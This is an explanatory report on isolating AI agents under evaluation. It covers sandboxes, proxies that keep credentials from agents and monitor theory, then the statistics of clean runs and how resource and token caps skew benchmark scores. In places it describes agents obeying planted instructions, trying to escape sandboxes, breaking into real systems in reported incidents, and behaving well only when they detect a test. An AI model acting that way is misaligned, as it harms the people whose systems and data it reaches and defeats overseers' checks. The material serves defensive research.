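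Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories, and Sandlock allowed or denied each one correctly. These checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary use, but they didn't include deliberate attempts to break the rules. Sandlock relies on the kernel being secure, and its memory and process limits are weaker against a hostile program than those set by control groups. Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine for running hostile code from many users on one computer.

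### What each outer layer shares with the host

A tester can apply Landlock and seccomp directly on the host or inside a larger enclosure. Enclosures differ mainly in how much of the host's software the agent's commands still use. A single flaw in that shared software could let the commands escape, so less sharing generally means stronger isolation.

| Outer layer | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Running cost |
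| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox, such as Sandlock | The kernel, and the host's own files where the rules permit | About 6 ms | Almost none for a database |
| Container, such as Docker | The kernel | About 260 ms | About 24% lower database throughput |
| Container with its own kernel layer, such as gVisor | The kernel, through far fewer kinds of request | Perhaps 200 ms | File reading 20–40% slower |
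| Virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware, plus the software that runs the machine and its virtual devices | Perhaps 100 ms or more | More memory, so fewer sandboxes per host |

The first two rows come from Wang and Zheng's benchmarks. The start-up times in the other two are much less certain. Wang and Zheng list about 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker but don't describe any measurement behind either number. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, puts Firecracker's start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds. These figures are too uncertain to show that a virtual machine starts faster than a container.

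gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself where it can, so a malformed request usually meets gVisor's code first. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the cost of reading files in sequence. A model's reply took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the connection delay hardly mattered. The file overhead could matter more for the coding agent, whose test suite may read thousands of files. gVisor also lacks some system calls, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks its isolation below that of a full virtual machine because it still relies on the host's operating system.

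A virtual machine has its own kernel. Firecracker is a stripped-down type, called a microVM, that offers only a few virtual devices and so leaves less code to attack. Sharing a kernel has effects even without an attack. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program for 80 minutes and, after the first ten, added a memory-hungry neighbour every ten minutes until there were seven. Ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down because they competed for the same locks inside the host's kernel. After a slower start, the Firecracker machine kept a steady speed. Such effects can also leak information through system load, as Lampson described in 1973.

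The main drawback of microVMs compared with containers is that they use more memory. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. This fourfold difference probably reflects both the overhead of microVMs and differences in the work, because DeepSeek uses containers for software engineering and microVMs for security tasks and for agents that operate a computer's desktop. In *Nanvix* (2026), an experimental operating system cut an application's memory use in a virtual machine to about a tenth of what it needed with Linux in a microVM. Much of the extra memory use therefore seems to come from the software inside and around the virtual machine, and it may fall.

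The comparison can depend on the tester's computer, because Docker Desktop on Mac and Windows laptops already runs containers inside a virtual machine. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) found that containers took 2.69 times as long to start there as with Docker running directly on Linux. It also found that writing to a container's own layered filesystem ran at 11–15% of the speed of writing to a directory mounted from outside. For an agent that writes many files, the choice of directory could therefore affect speed more than the choice of enclosure.

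Stronger sandboxes can also be awkward to work in. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS using 23 tests of everyday capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19 each, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the comparison, and some of the low scorers serve different purposes, but even the best two failed four tests. A developer who can't finish a task inside the sandbox has a reason to run the agent outside it.

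### Outbound access

The strictest setting is no network access, which works for many tasks if the tester prepares the sandbox well. GlucoAgent's programs never need to download anything, because the five scientific libraries they use are already installed. The coding agent could likewise start with all the libraries its project lists, but it couldn't download any others it turned out to need.

Testers who need to allow some network access can limit it to a short list of destinations. *FutureSim* (2026) replays old news in date order to test how well agents forecast world events, so the agent must not see anything published after the simulated date. The whole harness runs inside the sandbox and has to call the model, so the sandbox allows connections only to the model provider's addresses. DeepSeek's platform can allow or block individual services for each job. A sample configuration allows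 PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and blocks npm, its JavaScript counterpart.

Landlock's network rules identify destinations by port, and most websites use the same port, so a rule that permits one site permits nearly all of them. Numeric addresses are more precise, but services change them, so Podala Narasimha recommends rules that follow the service's name. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and keeps that address for the whole run. This prevents anyone from redirecting the name later, though a long run may lose contact with a service whose address changes. One address can also serve many unrelated sites, so permitting it may allow access to more sites than the tester intended.

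A proxy gives finer control. It is a program outside the sandbox that checks each request and forwards it if the rules allow. In *Flowsh* (2026), a shell designed for agents, the sandbox has no external network access, only a socket that leads to the proxy. Settings inside the sandbox direct programs to use that socket. If the sandbox had its own network access, a program could bypass the proxy by ignoring these settings, but here it has no other route out.

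A proxy can permit downloads from a site and block uploads to it, but only if it can read the traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally see little more than the destination. To see the rest, the proxy has to decrypt each connection and encrypt it again, and the programs in the sandbox have to trust a certificate that the tester installs. Sandlock leaves decryption off by default. When it is on, the proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so it needs as much protection as that data does.

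### Keys outside the sandbox, and OpenShell

The same proxy can keep credentials away from the agent, as Anthropic did when it moved access tokens out of its agents' containers. In Tracekit Box, the virtual machine holds a placeholder instead of the real key. When a request goes to the exact host the key belongs to, the proxy inserts the real key in one fixed place in the request. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else and removes the key from replies. If the agent prints every setting in its environment, by accident or because it followed planted instructions, it reveals the placeholder rather than the key.

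Claude Code can also let an agent use a key without seeing it, which the Handbook describes as "a grant of use". The agent can't copy the key or use it after the run, but during the run it can do anything the key permits at the host it is for. If the key for a code repository allows deletion, the agent can delete the repository. So the tester still has to choose a key with narrow permissions.

OpenShell, an open agent runtime from the chip company Nvidia, puts these pieces together. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how it handles a request:

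1. The user gives a gateway the agent's policy and credentials, and the gateway launches a supervisor for that agent.
2. Inside the sandbox, a small process called the broker starts the agent and confines its file access with Landlock.
3. When the agent tries to open a network connection, the broker intercepts the system call with seccomp and forwards it to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor checks the request against the policy. If the policy allows it, the supervisor adds any credential, opens the real connection and relays the data.

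The broker runs beside the agent and has no special privileges, so it would be inadequate as the final safeguard. OpenShell therefore adds an outer barrier that blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor, even if an agent got past the broker.

Accounts of OpenShell differ on where the supervisor runs. *Steerability via constraints* (July 2026) places it inside the sandbox, while Abdollahi and colleagues, writing in November, place it in a separate container or similar enclosure. The design may have changed in between. The later arrangement is stronger because it keeps the supervisor's keys and rules out of the sandbox, which an attacker would compromise first.

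Abdollahi and colleagues separate the agent and the supervisor further in their own system, Airlock, which runs them in different virtual machines. Special processor features keep each machine's memory private from the other and from the host. As long as the hardware and the supervisor's machine are sound, the agent can't read the keys, rewrite the policy or alter the supervisor's logs, even if it controls its whole virtual machine, including the kernel. In tests on a development board, this separation cut network throughput by 51–70% compared with running both in one virtual machine. That is tolerable for most agent tasks, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

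### Why a permitted service becomes part of the boundary

Even Airlock doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of the remote services its policy allows. The supervisor can confirm that a request goes to an approved destination, but it can't control what the destination does with it.

Suppose the tester lets the coding agent reach only one destination, an internal server that supplies software packages. The server may fetch packages from the internet on request, which gives the agent some indirect internet access. It may also accept uploads, which could let the agent change what other teams install. If the agent can exploit a flaw in the server, it gains whatever access the server has, which is usually far more than the sandbox allowed. A shared package service was involved in one of the failures of 2026. The agent can send information out even through a service that only answers lookups,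 because the service receives whatever text the agent puts in the query.

An agent in a sandbox can do whatever the sandbox's rules allow, plus whatever the services it can reach will do for it. The model provider is one of these services, and it may offer its own web search. FutureSim allowed connections only to the model provider, but still blocked the harness's web search and page-fetching tools.

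This is a reason to permit few services and to set each one up for untrusted callers. Sandboxes could, for example, have their own copy of the package server that holds only approved packages, accepts no uploads, stores no valuable keys and has no internet connection of its own. DeepSeek applies a similar principle to its training cluster, where one server is the only permitted path between the trusted machines and the sandboxes. That leaves one program to harden, although it has to handle the output of every untrusted command.

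*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design that removes almost all of an agent's direct access. The agent's process has no network access and can't read even its own workspace. It can contact only a broker, which handles and records every request for a file, a tool or the model. Direct access to the workspace would be faster, but the broker would then have no record of the agent opening a sensitive file.

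## What can isolation establish that evaluation cannot, and the reverse?

Kernels, proxies and brokers enforce limits in much the same way, by checking each step of a run before it takes effect and either allowing or refusing it. However well engineers build this mechanism, it can enforce only some rules. Most of the rest is left to evaluation, which covers far more kinds of behaviour but supports weaker conclusions.

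### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows only the steps so far. It can't see what the program will do later, or what the program would have done with different data. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

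1. Each run obeys or breaks the rule on its own, without comparison to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope of a later correction.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens.

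The rule that an agent must never write outside its workspace is a safety property, because any violation happens at a specific write. The kernel can check each write's destination beforehand and refuse any write that would break the rule. An enforceable rule can also depend on what the program did earlier. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and the monitor only has to record whether a read has happened.

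"The agent repairs the fault" is not a safety property, because no step definitely breaks the rule. However badly a run is going, a later edit might still repair the fault. For the same reason, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives an equivalent case for agents, from a benchmark that simulates customer service at a telephone company. A gate in front of the agent's tools can stop it from restoring a line after the records show that the contract has ended. But the gate cannot enforce "perform a diagnostic after every repair", because refusing other actions does not make the agent run the diagnostic. The harness could run it instead, and later theoretical work proved that monitors able to insert actions can enforce more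 rules than Schneider's can. However, someone has to specify the inserted action in advance, and if that action were a software repair, specifying it would mean doing the work assigned to the agent.

"The submitted code is correct" is a harder case, because submitting is a definite step that a monitor could in principle refuse, but incorrect code is difficult to recognise. Whether a function is correct depends on what it returns for untried inputs, and often on what the programmer wanted, and neither shows in the steps of the run. A tester can enforce a substitute, such as "never submit code that fails these forty tests", but code can pass all forty and still be wrong.

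It is even harder to establish that an agent's report is honest. A monitor could check claims like "all tests passed" against the log, but an agent can also mislead by choosing which true facts to report. Huang's framework combines several ways of checking agents but does not solve this problem.

Testers often deal with an unenforceable rule by enforcing a stricter one. No monitor can enforce exactly the rule "no secret leaks out", because whether an output reveals a password depends on what the output would have been with a different password. But a sandbox without a network stops the agent from sending anything to outside systems, secret or not. Schneider notes that such substitutes may also forbid harmless runs, and that the strictest forbids every run. A sandbox without a network, for example, stops a coding agent from downloading a missing library even when the download would leak nothing.

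His analysis also explains why sandboxes can combine mechanisms. If one monitor enforces a rule about files and another a rule about the network, a program run under both monitors obeys both rules. Sandboxes usually return an error instead of killing the program, but this doesn't extend the class of rules they can enforce.

The conditions are necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. "No program waits more than five seconds for the processor" is a safety property, because the wait becomes a violation at a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce it by stopping programs, because it can't stop time from passing. Processor caps have the same limitation.

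### What the guarantee assumes

When a monitor can enforce a rule, the guarantee covers every run, including runs of agents that nobody has tested. For this guarantee to hold, Schneider requires that the monitor can stop the program, that the program can't tamper with the monitor, and that the rule names every way of doing the forbidden thing. He warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

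For "never write outside W" on a Linux machine, the assumptions look like this:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel enforces its rules correctly | A flaw lets through a write that the rules forbid |
| The settings express what the tester intended | The tester has mounted a shared directory inside W, or an older kernel doesn't support one of the rules |
| The rule covers every channel | A permitted service writes a file elsewhere at the agent's request |
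| The agent can't alter the monitor | The process that checks requests keeps its rules where the agent can edit them |

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) sets out assumptions of this sort in full for a much more ambitious guarantee. The agent works under a contract written in formal logic. For example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000 and may send the customer's passport only to the consulate. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract, whatever happens while the call is running. A trusted gate program independently works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

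In the example, an email contains planted instructions to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to comply, but the gate blocks the attempt because the address isn't on the approved list. This check works without detecting the trick. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment from start to close, even if the agent is malicious.

None of the theorem's seven assumptions concerns the agent's intentions:

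- The program that checks proofs is sound.
- The formal description of each tool covers everything the tool can do.
- The gate's own routine starts the contract in a valid state and keeps it valid between calls.
- The gate's software runs as specified.
- The records describe the real world accurately.
- The contract's clauses are enough to give the protection that the parties want.
- The agent is isolated, so it affects the world only through the calls that the gate runs for it.

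Isolation here means that an agent can communicate only through tool calls, not through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes. A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call. Under this assumption, a tool can't have any effect with an agent running that it couldn't have had without one. The developers can therefore verify each tool once and rely on the result for every agent.

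Suppose instead that the agent could also reach a mailbox directly, and deleted messages while an approved tool was reading them. The tool's description would have to cover everything the agent might do during the call. If the agent could break the contract that way during any call, no call would be provably safe. The agent might also change something that the records don't show, and the gate would keep accepting valid proofs based on outdated records.

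Ciliberto and colleagues suggest satisfying the isolation assumption in practice by using a container or a lightweight virtual machine with no network route, except to the model provider if the contract allows it. This mathematical guarantee therefore depends partly on an ordinary sandbox.

The assumption that records are accurate is just as important. An agent can stay within its recorded budget and still overspend if a hotel charges a fee that is never recorded. Huang similarly notes that a gate can enforce "never restore a line whose record shows an ended contract", but it can enforce "never restore a line whose contract has ended" only if the record is current.

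An isolation argument of this kind still applies when a tester replaces one model with another, whereas the tester has to repeat an evaluation. But the new model can affect how much testers should trust the argument's assumptions. People who run agents in Linux containers assume that the kernel has no serious flaws, though they know only that no one has reported one that remains unpatched. A more skilled agent might find a flaw that earlier agents missed.

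### What a clean evaluation establishes

An evaluation can measure things that no monitor can enforce, such as how often an agent's repairs work or its reports are misleading. The result is a rate on the tasks the tester sampled. That rate is hardest to interpret when the agent never failed.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* addresses the same problem and gives the exact value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

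After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 100 failures in the next 10,000 runs. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. The result also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the runs.

| Independent clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Probability of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 23,500 |
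| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 65% |
| 70,400 | 0.004% | 5% |

The rate in the last column comes from the first count in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) of runs in which an agent broke into real systems. At that rate, a thousand runs would include no break-ins about 96% of the time.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results are good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it should barely shift the evaluator's estimate of which rate is correct. If the evaluator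 can run at most 100,000 prompts and the lower rate is still half the higher, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate to provide the same evidence. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate. A reproduced failure by the agent shows that it is capable of the behaviour, whereas no clean result can settle whether it is.

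This arithmetic depends on how many runs are independent. Huang's data consist of 456 runs, four on each of 114 tasks. If a behaviour never appeared in them, the upper bound on its rate would be 3/456, or 0.66%. But runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. If the task completely determined the outcome, there would be only 114 independent results, and the bound would be 2.6%.

Published results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. One of the OpenAI results came from repeated attempts at a single task. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Neither count of attempts can simply replace n in the formula, and a "0%"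 reported alone might be rounded.

A clean result also means little unless someone looked carefully for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from zero events. In Huang's data, the benchmark's own grader, which checks outcomes, failed 231 of the 456 runs (51%). Adding a program that checked the log against the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391 (86%). Two further methods brought it to 407, though a flag from those methods doesn't prove a failure. Huang doesn't treat the remaining 49 runs as compliant, since some requirements had no check.

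Finally, the test tasks have to resemble the ones that matter. Kaur lists this as a separate condition from sample size, and extra runs cannot make up for unrepresentative tasks. Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had not revealed the conduct seen in its 2026 incidents. None of those tests had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its intended scope. A related problem arises when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. A thousand clean runs may all reflect a single decision to behave well whenever the model detects a test.

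### Multiplying the two

Isolation and evaluation affect different factors of the same risk. An agent crosses the boundary when it tries to and the boundary fails, so for a large batch of runs:

expected crossings = runs × share of runs with an attempt × probability that the boundary fails per attempt

In an illustrative case, agents try to cross the sandbox boundary in 25% of 10,000 runs, and the boundary fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. That gives 2,500 attempts and 2.5 expected crossings. If better training cuts attempts by 90%, the expected number falls to 0.25. Making the boundary ten times as reliable has the same effect, and doing both reduces the number to 0.025.

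This calculation treats each attempt as independent, but sandboxes are usually copies of one another. A tester builds one container image and starts it 10,000 times, with the same kernel version and network rules. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 is the probability that the whole set-up has a flaw that lets every attempt through. Then usually no attempt succeeds, but one time in 1,000 all 2,500 do. The expected number of successes is still 0.001 × 2,500 = 2.5.

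| Illustrative case | Expected crossings | Probability of at least one | Crossings if the shared flaw exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate failures | 2.5 | 92% | – |
| Separate failures, 90% fewer attempts | 0.25 | 22% | – |
| Shared flaw | 2.5 | 0.1% | 2,500 |
| Shared flaw, 90% fewer attempts | 0.25 | 0.1% | 250 |

When runs share a flaw, cutting attempts by 90% reduces the number of crossings but hardly changes the chance of at least one, because 250 attempts are still enough to find the flaw. To make a crossing unlikely on a flawed set-up, the attempt rate would have to be well below 1 in 10,000 runs. Stopping at the first crossing prevents far more when failures share a cause than when they are separate and only a few more would have followed. It could prevent almost all of the 2,500 crossings, provided that someone notices in time and the runs aren't all going on at once.

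Different environments sometimes share a flaw. All four incidents that Anthropic reported happened in environments built by the same outside partner, and in each case a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

Layers of protection also add less when they share a weakness. If two barriers each fail independently in 1 of 1,000 attempts, an attempt gets through both only once in a million. But if both rely on the same kernel, a single flaw may defeat both, and the second then adds very little. Evaluations can share flaws too. In Huang's data, an automatic monitor and the benchmark's grader both flagged 161 runs, when 93 would have been expected if they were unrelated. Their agreement came from using the same labels, so it isn't independent confirmation.

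The formula also wrongly assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose 2,250 of the 2,500 attempts are clumsy retries of a blocked download that can never work, while the other 250 are skilled and succeed 1 time in 100. The expected number of crossings is again 2.5. Training that removed all the clumsy attempts would cut the attempt rate by 90% without preventing any crossings. An evaluator therefore needs to record what kinds of attempts an agent makes as well as how many. The attempt rate also depends on the model and the situation. In one simulated scenario, Anthropic found seriously harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs with one model and 30% with two newer ones.

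The formula fits misconfigurations badly, because an agent can cross a missing boundary without trying to. If the network is open by mistake, even an ordinary request for a software library leaves the sandbox. The number of crossings then depends on how often the agent's normal work uses the network, and choosing an agent that never tries to break a rule doesn't prevent them.

### Harm through permitted actions

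Both factors in the calculation concern crossings, but an agent can do damage without crossing anything. As Aravind (2026) writes in *AgentWall*, "A shell can run inside a container and still execute the wrong command." In one of Aravind's examples, a developer asks an agent to tidy a project directory, and it deletes the stale files but also some local configuration files that the developer wanted to keep. Every deletion is inside W, so "never write outside W" still holds.

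A disposable copy of the project would limit that loss, but it wouldn't help when the task requires the agent to act on something real. In one of Huang's customer-service runs, the agent read twice that a customer still had mobile data and told the customer so. It then sold the customer a top-up that only made sense for someone who had run out. The agent was allowed to sell top-ups because its job required it.

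As a remedy, Aravind proposes a layer that inspects each action before it runs and then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. In a test of 14 actions, the layer made the expected decision on 13. It refused a command to delete a temporary directory when it should have asked the user, because the rule matched the beginning of the path too broadly. The result is encouraging for rules about passwords or system files, but 14 hand-picked actions are too few to estimate a success rate. Such rules would also have allowed the top-up unless someone had thought to write one about customers with data left.

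Evaluation is better at finding such mistakes, since a grader can compare the sale with what the agent had just read. But it finds them only on tasks that somebody tests. If an agent behaves well on a thousand software repairs and then receives a billing task that nobody has tried, its clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave, and the sandbox permits whatever the billing task needs. Narrower permissions, a spending cap or human approval can reduce the possible damage, but none of them can distinguish a justified refund from an unjustified one of the same size.

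The coding agent's repair also leaves the sandbox, because someone copies it out of W to use it. It may contain a subtle fault, or a weakness that the agent added after reading planted instructions, even if every isolation rule held and all the tests passed. This is a version of Lampson's service that doesn't perform as advertised. Reviewers can treat the repair as untrusted code, read it, and run it with few privileges at first. Once they accept it, though, it runs with the product's access, which may include the customer data and network connections that the sandbox kept from the agent.

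## How do the limits change what an evaluation measures?

A sandbox's resource limits can make a correct repair fail its tests. Suppose the coding agent has fixed a fault in pydicom, the medical-image library whose tests Zheng and colleagues measured, and the tester has capped the container's memory at 2 gigabytes. That cap is more than seven times the run's average memory use but only about half its brief peak, so the kernel kills the test suite. The grader finds no passing test and scores the run as a failure.

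In the runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, memory use peaked about 65% of the way through on average, so a kill like this tends to come after the agent has done most of the work. If it happens while the agent is running the tests, the agent sees a failed command and may rewrite a repair that was already right. The agent gets no sign of a kill during grading. Both cases look like ordinary wrong answers unless the tester checks the kernel's count of kills.

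Losing the whole container is easier to spot. According to AISI's documentation, Inspect ends the attempt with an error status after failures such as a lost connection to a remote container.

### Limits that belong to the task

Some limits are part of what the test measures. If the task is to write a program for a device with 512 megabytes of memory, a program that needs a gigabyte is wrong. Time limits can work the same way when agents compete. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks for agents, with a public leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the developers of an agent called OB-1 had to resubmit their scores because they had used the wrong timeouts. OB-1 came first again with the correct ones. A later notice from Terminal-Bench lists the altered timeouts as cheating, though the developers said they hadn't known that this broke the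 rules.

Other limits just break the task. Terminal-Bench (2026) identified eight tasks in version 2.0 that had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, so an agent could do everything right and still fail some of the time. The valid approach was either the reference solution or one from a leading model. Version 2.1 fixed these tasks, along with others that had unclear instructions or relied on outside software that had since changed. Most of the agents the maintainers retested scored higher, but the resource fixes account for an unknown part of the gain.

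Many limits leave a task solvable but rule out some ways of solving it, and this affects scores more than the killed runs do.

### Anthropic's experiment with resource caps

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began with a discrepancy between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

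Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processor capacity and memory for each task. Container software has two settings for these resources, an allocation that it reserves in advance and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a momentary memory spike could end a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider, by contrast, let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

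Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives the fullest results for three of them:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

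The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

Between 1x and 3x, the extra room mostly saved runs that were going to fail anyway, because agents had been hitting the memory limit while pursuing approaches that weren't leading to a correct solution. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest came from approaches that the tighter caps had ruled out, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

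One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install the standard Python libraries for data science, and under a tight memory cap the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The cap therefore affects which AI model appears more capable.

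Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt was counted. The largest effect of resources in Anthropic's tests is therefore about as big as the largest swing from chance. Averaging repeated runs reduces the variation from chance, but it doesn't remove the effect of a cap that is too tight, because the cap affects every run. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points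 unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

It also recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met this requirement.

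The weakness of this rule is that almost any gap would count as "within noise" if the tester did only a few runs. Scores across the moderate settings in Anthropic's experiment varied by just under 2 points, and a p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose the resource settings for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the tasks with plenty of headroom, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so everyone has to rerun the tests.

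Identical settings can still produce different conditions when many agents are busy at once and their containers' caps add up to more than the machine has. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster and the reward depends on measured speed. They scored identical finished solutions on a machine that reserved each container's full allocation and on a crowded one. Over 32 tasks, crowding raised the reward by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. A second run with reserved resources differed from the first by only 1% on average.

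AlgoTune is an extreme case because it measures speed. For an ordinary repair, crowding matters mainly when it pushes a command past its timeout. Full reservation avoids the problem but wastes capacity. In one workload, it left the processors 77% idle over six hours. Li and colleagues instead hold back the model's reply until the machine has room to run the command it contains. The delay looks to the agent like a slow model, and the command then runs at nearly normal speed. Their system cut the average error to −4%. The wait still adds to elapsed time, so a tester with a tight limit on the whole attempt would need to exclude it.

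### Dangerous capabilities that a cap can hide

A score that is a few points too low is a minor problem for a company choosing a coding agent. It is more serious when the test measures whether a model can break into computer networks, because the developer could release the model with too few safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

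Attackers don't have to respect the tester's token limit. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI, working with the security company Irregular, allowed agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million let agents solve about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most attackers could afford.

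Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase takes between four and five doublings, at about 5.4 points each. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model almost always fails.

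A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that one test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, so a low cap can make evaluators underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

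The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI said in May that the longest task in this set was 12 hours. The cap doesn't hold back every model. In the May results, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

Outside cybersecurity the picture is mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets on five other benchmarks:

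| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
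| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

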